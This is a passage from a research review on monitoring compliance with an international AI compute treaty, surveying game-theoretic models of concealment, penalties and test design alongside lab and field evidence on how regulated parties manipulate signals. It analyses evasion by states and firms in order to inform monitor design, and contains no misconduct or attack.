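| Fast, and states respond to the advantage | 1.44 | 0.90 |

If states attempt secret programmes at a constant rate, the crash programme is almost completely effective against slow growth in concealment and almost useless against fast growth. This contrast is largely a result of the chosen scores, because concealment can reach 120 while detection stops at 82, so fast growth soon puts concealment permanently ahead. The last row is more informative about deterrence. Better detection catches hardly any more of the attempts in that row, but it reduces undetected attempts by more than a third because fewer states try.

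Allison and Herzog call their index a heuristic rather than a prediction. Neither side in it adjusts its investment in response to the other, so, unlike Baha's model, the index cannot show whether better detection provokes more hiding. Its main contribution is the finding that, when concealment is improving quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade.

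### The cost of exposing secrets

More monitoring may defeat partial concealment, but in Gan's account the cost of resources such as staff and equipment limits how much a treaty can provide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this cost is usually negligible and that the real obstacle is what else the inspectors might learn. For example, an inspector who checks that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

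In their model, one state may arm and its rival may respond with an attack or an arms build-up of its own. The first state can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to monitoring. Openness makes secret arming easier to detect, but may also improve the rival's prospects in a war. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be good enough to deter the first state from cheating, but must not reveal so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

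An example with invented numbers shows how the requirements can conflict. The two states share a total value of 10, and value each round at 90% of the one before. Secret arming costs 0.1 a round and succeeds 20% of the time. War is worth 4.9 to the monitoring state and 4 to the other, or 8 to the other if it has managed to arm. Spies and satellites detect nothing, so all detection depends on openness. Whatever military advantage the monitoring state gains from openness, the other loses. Coe and Vaynman's formulas then give the following limits on the chance of detecting secret arming in each round:

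| Military gain to the monitoring state from full openness | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest detection rate that is safe | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 60% | 82% | Yes |
| 1 | 69% | 41% | No |

Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, the states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. Exposing military secrets lowers the maximum amount of monitoring that is safe, because the monitoring state has more to gain by attacking. It also raises the minimum needed to deter cheating, because a state that has already exposed its secrets has less to lose from punishment.

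This conflict is worse when commercial activity can hide cheating. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors need more intrusive access to reach the same confidence when a banned capability resembles civilian activity. They also expect inspections to expose more when the banned activity shares a site with other secrets. A large AI data centre may have both problems, since the same chips could serve customers, train a company's next model and process military intelligence.

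*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) adds that better concealment makes agreements less likely because it forces the monitor to seek more transparency. In the extension of Gan's game, 30% concealment raises the necessary monitoring by 43%. If exposure grows in proportion to monitoring, it also rises by 43%, even for a country that never meant to cheat.

A rough way to include exposure in Gan's game is to add it to the price of monitoring. The agreement cannot start if the total price exceeds 47 per unit. Resources cost 27, so a security cost above 20 per unit would prevent it. This method probably understates the problem, because Coe and Vaynman's security requirement is an absolute limit. A state that feared an attack would not accept more exposure just because cooperation had become slightly more valuable.

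The article also identifies two ways to reduce the conflict. Satellites and other tools that need no permission expose nothing new, because a rival can use them with or without an agreement. For tools that do need permission, it helps if the inspected state can decide what they collect and check that they collect nothing else.

### Demands for access that feed on themselves

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that these problems reinforce one another in AI monitoring. His example is close to the reference case, an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare all training runs above a set amount of computing. A state that fears what a rival could learn from its data will provide less of it. The rival then has less evidence of compliance and asks for more access, which increases the first state's fear. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining uncertainty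 to demand stricter checks.

Better data analysis may not break this cycle. AI tools that help a monitor spot a prohibited run can also extract a laboratory's research schedule from the same records or, years later, from stored copies. An inspected state has to consider what future tools could reveal, so it may restrict its data further as the monitor's abilities improve. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

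Daley's argument is qualitative, and whether the cycle keeps escalating depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that each request for access makes the state withhold enough data to prompt another request 60% as large. The requests eventually add up to 2.5 times the first one. At 90% they add up to 10 times the first, and at 100% or more the total grows without limit. Daley does not estimate this percentage, which probably varies with the relationship between the states and the kind of data involved.

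The figure would be lower if a monitor could learn whether a state was complying without learning anything else. Daley calls this property filterability and says it is still conjecture whether monitoring of advanced AI chips can achieve it against a determined state. Of the methods described earlier, bandwidth limits come fairly close to it, while re-running declared work exposes code and model weights. A monitor that chose its methods only by how many violations they caught might therefore choose ones that a compliant state would refuse.

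## Theory: alarm rules and penalties that allow for manipulation

In most of the models so far, the monitor draws the best conclusion from the evidence it has, and violators plan around that. A monitor could sometimes do better by announcing a different rule beforehand and keeping to it, because states decide how much to hide based on how they expect the monitor to react. Similarly, a state will do more to avoid being caught when the penalty is larger.

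### Reacting less than the evidence warrants

In the earlier muddled-information example, the meter was perfect, the stakes were k = 2, and programme size θ and concealment ability g were unrelated and each had variance 1. The monitor's equilibrium weight on the reading was 0.50. Frankel and Kartik ask what happens if the monitor commits to a weight b before states decide how much to hide.

A state that expects weight b hides 2bg units, so its reading is θ − 2bg. The monitor multiplies the reading by b and adds a constant that makes its response right on average. Two errors remain. The monitor under-reacts to real differences in programme size, which leaves an error of (1 − b)θ, and it mistakes differences in hiding for differences in size, which adds an error of 2b²g (with θ and g measured from their averages). The expected squared error is therefore:

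(1 − b)² + 4b⁴

| Weight (b) | Error from under-reacting | Error from differences in hiding | Total | Best weight once the readings are in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.20 |

The total is lowest at a weight of about 0.42. If states kept hiding as much as before, lowering the weight slightly from 0.50 would barely increase the monitor's error, because 0.50 is the best weight for the readings it gets in equilibrium. But a lower weight also makes states hide less, which improves the readings. At 0.42, the monitor's error is 8% lower than in equilibrium, and states spend 30% less on hiding.

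The last column shows why the promise is hard to keep. Once states have hidden only as much as they would for a weight of 0.42, the monitor's best weight for the readings is 0.59, and switching to it would cut the monitor's error to 0.41. States that foresee the switch will hide more. If they hide as much as they would for a weight of 0.50 and the monitor keeps its promise anyway, its error is 0.51, slightly worse than if it had promised nothing.

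An 8% improvement is modest, but the gain is larger if states with big programmes are also better at hiding them. If the correlation between programme size and hiding ability is 0.5, committing to a weight of 0.34 lowers the error from 0.75 to 0.64. The monitor also has more reason to break its commitment, because doing so could then lower the error to 0.45.

Frankel and Kartik recommend weakening the response most for the data that are easiest to manipulate. Under a treaty, monitors could react cautiously to power readings, which an operator can shift by slowing its chips, and more strongly to evidence that is harder to fake. But their main result concerns accuracy alone. They note that a decision maker who also wants to change behaviour may need to react more strongly, and a monitor that hopes to shrink prohibited programmes is in a similar position.

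### Larger penalties and the return on hiding

The economist Gary Becker (1968) made the classic argument that penalties should be as large as possible. Inspections cost money, so an enforcer can save by inspecting less and raising the penalty until violators expect to lose as much as before. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, shows that the largest penalty may not be best if offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught, because a larger penalty leads them to spend more on hiding, as in Baha's model.

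Whether Becker's swap still works depends on how hiding and monitoring interact. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a violation is worth 1.8 to a state, and a state that did not hide would face the same expected penalty, 2.4, in every row. In the "fixed cut" version, spending an amount a on hiding lowers the detection rate by 10√a percentage points, however much monitoring there is. In the "proportional cut" version, it multiplies the detection rate by e^(−a). The expected losses include what the state spends on hiding.

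| Detection rate without hiding | Penalty | Detection rate, fixed cut | Expected loss, fixed cut | Detection rate, proportional cut | Expected loss, proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 58% | 2.36 | 25% | 1.88 |
| 30% | 8 | 26% | 2.24 | 13% | 1.88 |
| 15% | 16 | 7% | 1.76 | 6% | 1.88 |

If hiding cuts the detection probability by a fixed amount, the harshest penalty fails because the state's expected loss drops below 1.8, so it cheats. If the cut is proportional, trading monitoring for a harsher penalty doesn't weaken deterrence, because each unit of hiding removes fewer percentage points when there is less monitoring. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, studies the proportional case and finds that the maximum penalty is best whenever hiding responds more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity. He also finds that tougher policies can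 reduce arrests while offences increase.

Both versions probably occur in AI monitoring. Doctoring a meter hides a share of what the meter would reveal, so it has less effect if the monitor takes fewer readings. Intimidating a likely whistleblower removes one source of exposure, which helps the violator about as much whether inspectors visit twice a year or twenty times.

*Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2016) finds that the best fine is always the maximum when inspections are a surprise, but may be smaller when the regulator announces them. The case for extreme penalties is therefore weaker under a treaty that gives operators a week to prepare for each visit.

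Heavy penalties may also worsen the violations that remain. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) model price-fixing cartels and find that a higher fine can raise the overcharge instead of increasing deterrence, because cartels that invest in avoiding detection have less to fear from a serious offence. This happens in their model only under a leniency programme, so a treaty that rewards confessions might be more prone to this effect than one that doesn't.

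### Graduated or all-or-nothing sanctions

How a penalty varies with the reported outcome matters as well as its size. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) models two parties who share a risk, one of whom can misrepresent the outcome at a cost. For a broad class of costs, the best contract that gives no reason to falsify sets the same payment for all of the lowest outcomes. Above those, the payment rises by less than the reported outcome does, so the change in payment is too small to make a false report worthwhile.

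The treaty equivalent would be a tolerance band followed by sanctions that rise gently. Suppose hiding 10,000 chips costs a state $0.8 billion and the monitor's readings have no random error. Under a single $2 billion sanction, any state up to 25,000 chips over the alarm level will pay to hide the excess. If the sanction instead rises by $0.7 billion for every 10,000 chips over that level, no state gains by hiding chips.

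But a state whose readings are honest may still be cheating. If 10,000 chips of prohibited training are worth $1 billion to the state, a $0.7 billion sanction will not stop it. Raising the sanction to $1.1 billion will not stop it either, because the state can hide the chips for $0.8 billion and still gain $0.2 billion. In this example, a graduated sanction can prevent both hiding and cheating only if hiding costs more than the training is worth. If hiding cost $1.2 billion, the $1.1 billion sanction would prevent both. Measures that make hiding expensive, such as the bandwidth limits described earlier, therefore also determine how steep a useful sanction can be.

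### Pass-fail tests for operators who can cheat

In some treaty decisions, a monitor can only certify a training run as legal or challenge it. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, design tests for such two-outcome decisions when the tested party can secretly falsify the test's inputs. Their motivating example is carmakers' "defeat devices", software that cut a vehicle's emissions only during regulators' tests.

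Their best test sets a passing standard stricter than the real one. Compliant parties that fall just short of it falsify their results to pass, while violators would have to falsify more than is worthwhile. When falsification is easy, the test must also pass some violators at random, so that they have no reason to falsify a better result.

Suppose that runs range from 10% above the treaty limit to 20% below it, that most are legal, and that a pass is worth 1 to the operator. If the cost of doctoring rises in proportion to the change in the reading, their formulas give the following tests:

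| Cost of lowering the reading by 10% of the limit | Reading needed for a certain pass | Pass rate just over the limit | Pass rate 10% over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% of the limit | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 80% of the limit | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 80% of the limit | 60% | 40% |
| 0 | None | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, an operator just over the limit would have to spend 1, the full value of a pass, to reach the standard. An operator at 95% of the limit spends 0.5, gets a reading of 90% and passes. The monitor makes no mistakes, although some innocent operators have to spend on doctoring.

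In the second row, an operator just over the limit could doctor its reading to meet the standard, lose 0.8 by doing so, and still come out 0.2 ahead. If the monitor failed every honest reading from these operators, they would doctor their readings to guarantee a pass. Passing 20% of their honest readings is just enough to remove the gain from doctoring. When operators lose nothing by doctoring, no test can tell legal runs from illegal ones. The monitor then passes everyone, because most runs are legal.

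This design avoids part of the commitment problem. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the monitor has to commit only to the test, not to how it will use the result. If the equipment reports only "pass" or "fail", the monitor's best choice is to accept that report. Governments would still have to approve a device designed to clear some violators.

Limiting what the monitor sees does not preserve the benefit of the muted weight in the same way. In the example with k = 2, a monitor could add random error to its own meter until the best weight fell to 0.42. States would hide less, but the added error would lose more information than the reduced hiding saved, and the monitor's squared error would rise from 0.50 to 0.58.

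### Penalising concealment separately

A treaty could punish tampering as a separate offence. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, doubts that such penalties work well, because although they discourage hiding, they also give anyone who still hides more to lose if discovered, and so more reason to avoid detection.

A small penalty for tampering can make detection worse, while a large one can make it better, though both make violating less attractive. In the proportional-cut example, with a 60% detection rate and a penalty of 4 for violating, a violator spends 0.88 on hiding and gets caught 25% of the time. Adding a penalty of 2 for tampering, which applies only when the monitor finds the violation, raises spending on hiding to 1.28 and lowers the chance of being caught to 17%. With a tampering penalty of 4, hiding is no longer worthwhile, and a state that violated anyway would be caught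 60% of the time.

The conclusion is less mixed if tampering leaves its own trace, such as a broken seal. Suppose each unit spent on hiding adds one unit of expected penalties, whether or not the monitor finds the violation. The violator then spends only 0.18 on hiding, and its chance of being caught rises from 25% to 50%. This favours investing in seals and tamper-evident meters, combined with penalties that do not depend on proving what the operator was hiding.

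Perez-Richet and Skreta find that a monitor that always noticed falsification could get a perfect result by committing to fail anyone who falsifies. Some arms control treaties ban concealment outright, which follows similar logic.

Even without that commitment, the monitor benefits from being able to notice tampering. For example, suppose 30% of a group of clusters are compliant, and wrongly passing a violator does as much harm as correctly passing a compliant cluster does good. A test might give compliant clusters a clear pass two-thirds of the time and an ambiguous result otherwise, while violators fail six times in seven and otherwise get an ambiguous result. The monitor accepts ambiguous results unless it has noticed tampering, in which case it rejects them all. An operator then gains nothing by tampering, even if tampering is free, and the monitor gets two-thirds of the benefit of perfect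 information. If the monitor could not notice tampering and tampering were free, it would get no information.

A ban on concealment conflicts with the secret-falsification test above, which relies on compliant operators to doctor their readings. A treaty that adopted the ban would have to move the passing standard back towards the real limit. The ban also does not address commercial cover, because a state does not tamper with anything by running a large legal AI industry.

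### Published or secret alarm levels

Muted weights and strict pass-fail tests work only if states know the rule. A monitor that secretly decided to under-react would not reduce hiding, because states respond to the reaction they expect.

Keeping the alarm level secret can help the monitor when the sanction is all-or-nothing. In the earlier example of such a sanction, a state one unit above a known alarm level hid 0.78 units and had a 59% chance of setting off the alarm. Suppose the state has to guess the level, and its guess is right on average but has a variance of 3. To the state, this is like facing a much noisier meter, so it hides only 0.38 units. The monitor's meter is as accurate as before, so the chance of an alarm rises to 73%. A state two units above the level hides slightly more than it would if it knew the level, but its chance of setting off the alarm barely changes.

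The advantage of an unpublished alarm level would probably fade as states learned its approximate value from each alarm. An unpublished level also leaves compliant operators unsure how much margin to keep, and makes an accusation harder to defend in public. A sensible compromise would be to publish the limits and the scale of sanctions but keep secret which jobs inspectors will check and when. This preserves surprise, which matters most in Dechenaux and Samuel's model, without hiding the commitments meant to change behaviour.

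### Whether states could keep a promise of restraint

Suppose a government has promised to use a weight of 0.42, other states have believed it, and a reading comes in 30,000 chips higher than expected. Its analysts' best estimate is that the programme is about 17,700 chips larger than average, but the promise requires it to respond as if the figure were 12,600. Political opponents who saw the same analysis could accuse the government of ignoring about 5,000 chips. The government could correctly reply that its restraint had made the reading more trustworthy, but that would be hard to explain to the public.

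Repeated dealings could give the monitor a reason to keep its promise. Breaking the promise reduces its squared error by 0.05 once, but if states never trusted it again, its error would be 0.04 higher in every later period. A monitor that cared only about accuracy would therefore keep its promise as long as it valued each period at more than about 56% of the one before. Most governments are probably that patient over periods of a few months.

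That calculation does not hold if one mistake can settle the contest. Squared error treats underestimating a programme as no worse than overestimating it by the same amount. In Gan's game, by contrast, a country's payoff falls from 2.5 to 0.6 if it keeps pausing while its rival secretly advances. If the rival's lead then became permanent, there might be no later periods in which a reputation for restraint could help. Muted responses are therefore more plausible when a country slightly exceeds a low compute limit than when there are signs of a training run that could decide the rivalry.

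Governments may also respond too weakly. Frankel and Kartik's monitor wants its response to match the evidence, but real sanctions also hurt the governments that impose them. Under the harsher assumptions in Gan's simulation, the leader would rather do nothing than restart a dangerous race. A government in that position would find it easy to hold back but would need help committing to punish a serious violation.

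Restraint is harder when several rivals watch the same state. Frankel and Kartik observe that a single bank that underused credit data would lose out to its competitors, so a competitive market tends to settle at the equilibrium weight. A country that reacted mildly to suspicious readings would bear the risk alone, while all its allies would benefit from the reduction in hiding. A joint inspectorate with a published scale of responses could share that risk. But its members would keep their own satellites and spies, and the treaty could not make them ignore what those found.

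## Experiments and field studies of signal manipulation

In the models, jammers weigh the benefits of jamming against its drawbacks, and observers subtract the jamming they expect. Economists have tested both assumptions on students in laboratories, where the experimenter knows the truth that the observers have to guess. They have also studied firms and officials whose reports could later be checked against better measurements. People do manipulate signals when they benefit from it, and observers correct for the manipulation, but less reliably than in the models.

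### Jamming in the laboratory

Kloosterman (2022) tests the predation story in *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games*. An entrant and an incumbent compete over many rounds. The entrant sees its own profits but not demand or the incumbent's actions, and when demand is high the incumbent can set a predatory price to drive the entrant out. The three treatments differ only in the discount factor, which is how much later rounds count relative to the present one.

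Jamming costs money now and pays off later, so the theory predicts more of it among patient players. It also predicts that only impatient players can reach the efficient outcome. The results matched these predictions, since jamming was more common and efficiency was lower when the discount factor was higher. This supports the prediction that higher stakes increase manipulation, because a higher discount factor increases the incumbent's gain from keeping its rival out.

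The entrants did worse than the theory predicts, often staying out of the market even when the incumbent was not jamming. A treaty monitor that made the same mistake would fail to act on undistorted, informative readings, and the violator would go unchallenged without having to conceal anything.

Two laboratory tests of Holmström's career model gave opposite results. The simpler one, *Career concerns incentives* (Koch, Morgenstern and Raab, 2009), used 84 students in Bonn and London. In each of 12 rounds, three "managers" each received a random ability between 0 and 19, which no manager could see, and chose an effort between 0 and 19, with higher effort costing more. Four "firms" then bid for them. A firm earned the ability of any manager it hired minus the wage, so effort was pure waste, much as concealment is under a treaty. In one treatment the firms saw only the sum of ability and effort.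 In the other they also saw ability, which made jamming pointless.

Irlenbusch and Sliwka (2003), in *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market*, ran an earlier, richer version with 112 students in Erfurt. Managers worked for two periods, firms made wage offers before each one, and managers' effort increased the employer's profit. Managers who wanted a better second wage had a reason to jam the signal in the first period, but only if their ability was hidden.

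| Experiment | Average effort, ability hidden | Average effort, ability revealed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 6.96 | 4.17 | Up to 12 if hidden, 0 if revealed |
| Irlenbusch and Sliwka, first period | 3.54 | 5.60 | 12 if hidden, 0 if revealed |

In the Erfurt experiment, revealing ability increased effort. Koch and colleagues attribute this to gift exchange. When effort benefits the employer, a manager can use it to repay a good wage or to build a reputation for doing so, and both work better if the employer can see the effort. Their own design rules this out because effort is worthless to the firms and wages are paid only once. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't clearly account for why effort in the hidden treatment was only about half as high in Erfurt as in their own experiment. Koch and colleagues suggest that opacity may have helped the Erfurt players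 settle on a low-effort equilibrium.

Hiding a training run does not benefit the monitor, so the treaty case is closer to the design without gifts. But the Erfurt result calls for care in interpreting conduct under better monitoring, because once a monitor can see what a state is really doing, the state may work harder to make a good impression, which is signalling rather than jamming.

Even in the simpler experiment, the size of the jamming effect is uncertain. Managers whose ability was visible still chose an average effort of 4.17, although effort could not earn them anything. Koch and colleagues attribute this to mistakes, which can only raise effort when the best choice is zero. If mistakes added as much when ability was hidden, the incentive to jam would explain only 2.8 of the 6.96 units of effort chosen in that case, or 40%. That share is probably too low, because the best choice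 with hidden ability lies in the middle of the range, where errors in both directions partly cancel.

### How well observers correct

The wage experiment provides a check on the linear model's rule for how much to hide, which is that the cost of the last unit equals the signal weight times the stakes. If wages rose one for one with the manager's result, effort would stop at 12, because the twelfth unit costs 0.91 and the thirteenth costs 1.10. But the two highest offers rose by only about 0.47 for each unit of effort. At that rate, effort would stop at 5, because the fifth unit costs 0.46 and the sixth costs 0.53.

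Koch and colleagues likewise calculate that 5 was the most profitable effort against the offers firms actually made. Managers exceeded it by about two units, but this reduced their profit by only about 0.2 a round, compared with an average profit of nearly 11. Their jamming was therefore roughly what the theory implies for the signal weight they faced. The weight itself departed further from the prediction.

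Some of that caution was sensible. Managers chose widely different levels of effort, and half of the firms said afterwards that they had noticed. As in the muddled-information model, differences in manipulation make a signal less informative. Ability had a variance of about 33 and effort a variance of about 24, so a firm that could not tell the managers apart should have put a weight of roughly 0.58 on the signal. Average offers rose by only about 0.4 per unit of the signal. But firms also under-reacted when they could see ability on the screen, raising their average offers by 0.58 per unit of ability instead of 1. Some of the gap therefore came from clumsy bidding rather than suspicion.

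The firms' beliefs about managers' ability were more accurate than their bids. After the eighth round, the experimenters asked firms what ability they would expect of a manager with each possible result, and the average answers were close to the truth. At the end, firms estimated managers' average effort at 9.38, well above the actual 6.96. So they overestimated the manipulation overall, but allowed for it fairly accurately when judging ability from a given result.

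The firms still lost money, at least at first. In the first six rounds, 77% of the offers that managers accepted produced a loss for the firm, compared with 36% in the last six. Managers took the highest offer about 97% of the time, so the most optimistic firm usually set the wage, even though the firms judged correctly on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. Something similar could happen in a joint inspectorate that challenges a state only if every member agrees, because the least suspicious member would decide, however accurate the members were on average.

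Kluger and Slezak (2018), in *Signal jamming models of fraudulent misreporting and economic prospects*, find larger errors. In their experiment, managers report a company's results, truthfully or not, and investors bid for its shares in boom, middling and bust conditions. In theory, managers always exaggerate by the same amount, up to the highest possible report, and investors subtract that amount from any report below the maximum. In the experiment, managers exaggerated and investors corrected only some of the time.

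Managers also exaggerated more often, and by more, when the true result was poor, yet investors adjusted low reports by less than high ones. If violators likewise hid more when their programmes were larger, a monitor that added back the average amount of concealment would underestimate the large programmes, which matter most, and overestimate the small ones.

Investors also corrected high reports more in booms than in busts, although the managers' reporting did not vary with economic conditions. Treaty monitors who behaved the same way might discount a rival's readings during a diplomatic crisis and accept them during a thaw, without any evidence that tampering had changed.

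### A second source that can also lie

In the linear model, adding an independent sensor that the state could not tamper with cut concealment by a third. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) tests a second source that can be corrupted. In each of 30 rounds, two senders see a number between −100 and 100, and a decision-maker guesses whether it is positive or negative. One sender always wants the guess to be "positive" and the other "negative". Either can misreport, at a cost proportional to the size of the lie.

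Adding a second sender did not improve decisions on average, even though the decision-maker could then compare two reports instead of interpreting a single biased one. Each sender spent about as much on lying as a lone sender did, so total spending on lies roughly doubled. The senders were worse off because each persuaded the decision-maker less often. Decision-makers sometimes trusted too much and sometimes too little, although in theory they could have learned everything they needed from either one sender or two.

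In treaty monitoring, the second sender is like a rival government that accuses a state of cheating and offers its own intelligence as proof. An inspectorate that hears from both governments may learn little more than it would from one, because each has a reason to distort. The experiment is not evidence against using a satellite image that neither side can alter as the second source.

Some lies are also safer for the liar because they remain deniable. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2019) ran a repeated game in which experts made announcements to investors, who could later detect some lies but not the deniable ones. When experts could build a reputation, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. Competition without reputation led to more detectable lies and never protected investors.

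This is a problem for treaties that rely on reputation. A government that cares about its reputation would avoid breaking a seal or forging a log that inspectors could later check, but it might still hide training among commercial jobs, where it could always claim an innocent explanation. Inspectors could then find less tampering even though governments cheat as much as before.

### Tampering by regulated firms and officials

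Field studies of manipulation need a way to estimate what the honest reading would have been. In China, this became possible when the government automated its air-quality monitors. Local officials had previously been able to alter readings before passing them to the central government. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compares reported pollution before and after each city switched. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne dust, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Automating the monitors would not have made the air dirtier, so if the automatic readings were accurate, the old reports had been about a quarter too low.

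Under-reporting was greater in more polluted cities, just as misreporting was greater among managers with poor results in the fraud experiment. The linear model, in which concealment does not depend on the truth, fails here too. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, so residents had apparently not been fully correcting the official figures, even though they could sense the pollution when they breathed.

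Automatic monitoring alone may not prevent misreporting when a plant operates the monitor. *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared sulphur dioxide readings from continuous monitors in power-station chimneys with satellite measurements. After tougher limits took effect in July 2014, the monitor readings fell by about 14% on average. The satellite measurements broadly supported the reported improvement in regions where the new limits were less strict, but not where they were strictest.

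The pattern fits the prediction that higher stakes lead to more manipulation, since the discrepancy appeared where compliance would have cost most. It does not prove tampering at any particular plant, because a satellite measures all emissions from an area, including those from other factories and homes. The comparison also suggests that an independent signal does not deter manipulation just by existing. Regulators enforced the limits with the chimney readings, so plant managers probably did not expect anyone to check those readings against satellite data.

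*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which polluters and their auditors knew that checks would follow. Plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to please them. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Even if every reported violation was real, the audits caught at most about one violator in eight.

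The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if sanctions are all-or-nothing. The earlier result that violators far above the limit hide little depends on each additional unit of concealment being harder than the last. But an auditor can write down a much lower number as easily as a slightly lower one, so little stops large violators from hiding too. For AI monitoring, this makes a log that the operator fills in more vulnerable than a power reading, which the operator can change only by altering how the chips run or by tampering with the meter.

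The researchers randomly assigned 473 plants to the old system or a new one. Under the new system, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that independent teams would repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also earned bonuses for accuracy. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was complying, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

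This is strong evidence that independent checks reduce manipulation, because the plants that faced them were chosen at random. It also shows that honest reporting reduced the underlying violation, which the laboratory experiments could not test. But the reform changed the auditors' pay, assignment and supervision together, so the results cannot be credited to the random re-measurements alone. A treaty body that copied only the re-measurements, while letting each government choose and pay its own inspectors, might achieve much less.

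Firms can also manipulate a signal without breaking the rules. Reynaert and Sallee, in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), compared the official fuel consumption of cars in Europe with what Dutch drivers used on the road. For older models the gap was roughly a tenth. After the European Union introduced carbon dioxide standards based on the laboratory test, the gap grew to around half for cars sold in 2014. Carmakers could exploit tolerances in the test procedure, so a large part of the apparent improvement existed only in the laboratory. As with the power plants, the signal became less accurate when more depended on it.

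Reynaert and Sallee also conclude that buyers probably gained on balance, even if the ratings fooled them, because gaming the test was cheaper than building more efficient cars and manufacturers passed on some of the saving in lower prices. The harm fell on people affected by the emissions. A gamed measurement can persist when the parties closest to it have little reason to complain. Under a treaty, a cloud company and its government might both benefit from a broad definition of inference, while the rival state would be worse off.

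### The coffee price war

All these cases involve hidden manipulation, but signal jamming can also happen openly, as it did in the coffee market. In *Predatory Pricing*, a paper in the US Justice Department's archive, Bolton, Brodley and Riordan use "signal jamming" to mean open price cuts that spoil a rival's market test. They call the secret version "test market" predation.

In the 1970s, General Foods sold 43% of the coffee in the eastern United States, mostly under its Maxwell House brand. Procter & Gamble wanted to bring its Folger brand to the region and began trials in a few cities in 1971. General Foods responded by selling Maxwell House below its average variable cost in those cities, in some for a year or longer. At times it charged less than the price of the unprocessed beans. In Syracuse it also launched a coffee under another name in packaging that imitated Folger's. It did not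 cut prices in cities that Folger had not entered, although it faced long-standing competition there too.

Procter & Gamble could see all of this but still could not tell how many people would buy Folger at normal prices, because nobody was selling coffee at normal prices. Likewise, a monitor can correct for a known power cap only if it knows how the cap changed the reading. If a state openly ran its data centres erratically during every inspection period, the monitor would know that the readings were abnormal but could not work out the normal ones. This kind of jamming does not have to be hidden, though the monitor can at least hold the conduct against the state.

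A numerical example in Bolton and colleagues suggests that a little interference may be enough to make a test not worth buying. An entrant thinks there is a 30% chance of high demand, which would bring a profit of $50,000 before the cost of entry, and a 70% chance of low demand, which would bring $10,000. Entry costs $30,000, so entering without a test loses money on average. A perfect market test costs $5,000 and lets the entrant go ahead only when demand is high. The test is worth 0.3 × $20,000, or $6,000, which is $1,000 more than it costs. If jamming made the test miss high demand one time in six, that margin would disappear. Similarly, a monitor that can barely justify the cost of inspections might abandon them after modest interference.

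Procter & Gamble made no further moves in the East for several years and took eight years to complete its expansion. General Foods' internal documents showed that delay was its explicit goal. It is harder to say how much of the delay came from spoiled information, because a company that has just lost money in a price war may hesitate for fear of another one, even if it has learned all it wanted to know. The Federal Trade Commission's own economic witnesses attributed the delay only partly to distorted market tests. The Commission found the pricing lawful in 1984 because General Foods held only 24% of the national market and lacked the power to exclude competitors.

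Bolton and colleagues propose identifying such conduct by comparing the suspect's behaviour where the rival is trying to learn something with its behaviour elsewhere. A treaty monitor could borrow this method by comparing a data centre's workloads during announced inspection periods with those at other times, provided it had some record of the other times that the operator had not prepared for.

### From firms and students to states

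The evidence on stakes probably applies best to states. Students worked out roughly how much jamming was worthwhile for about €10 to €15 a session, or a similar sum in pounds. Plants and carmakers appear to have manipulated more when regulators put more weight on a measurement. A government deciding whether to hide a strategic programme would have more to gain and could hire specialists to calculate how much to hide.

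The evidence on whether a monitor would learn to correct for manipulation is less encouraging. The firms in Koch and colleagues' experiment learned from their mistakes because at the end of each round they saw the true ability of everyone they had hired, and an overgenerous offer lost them money at once. Even so, more than a third of accepted offers still lost money in the second half of the experiment. Managers, whose mistakes rarely caused a loss, learned more slowly. Under a treaty, the monitor would probably learn more slowly than the violator. A monitor that missed a hidden training run might not find out for years, while a violator would know immediately whether an inspector had challenged it. The monitor may never see a dozen confirmed cases, let alone a dozen involving the same state and type of meter.

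The successful remedies in the field also relied on authority that treaty bodies usually lack. The Chinese government could replace its cities' monitors, and Gujarat's regulator could change who paid the auditors. Legal proceedings in the United States exposed General Foods' plans. Under a treaty, a state has to agree to an inspector's meter and can refuse to hand over documents, and no court can readily compel it to comply. The effects of automation and independent audits are therefore better evidence of what a treaty could achieve if states accepted such checks than of how states would behave if they kept control of the instruments.

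## The arms control record of concealment and civilian cover

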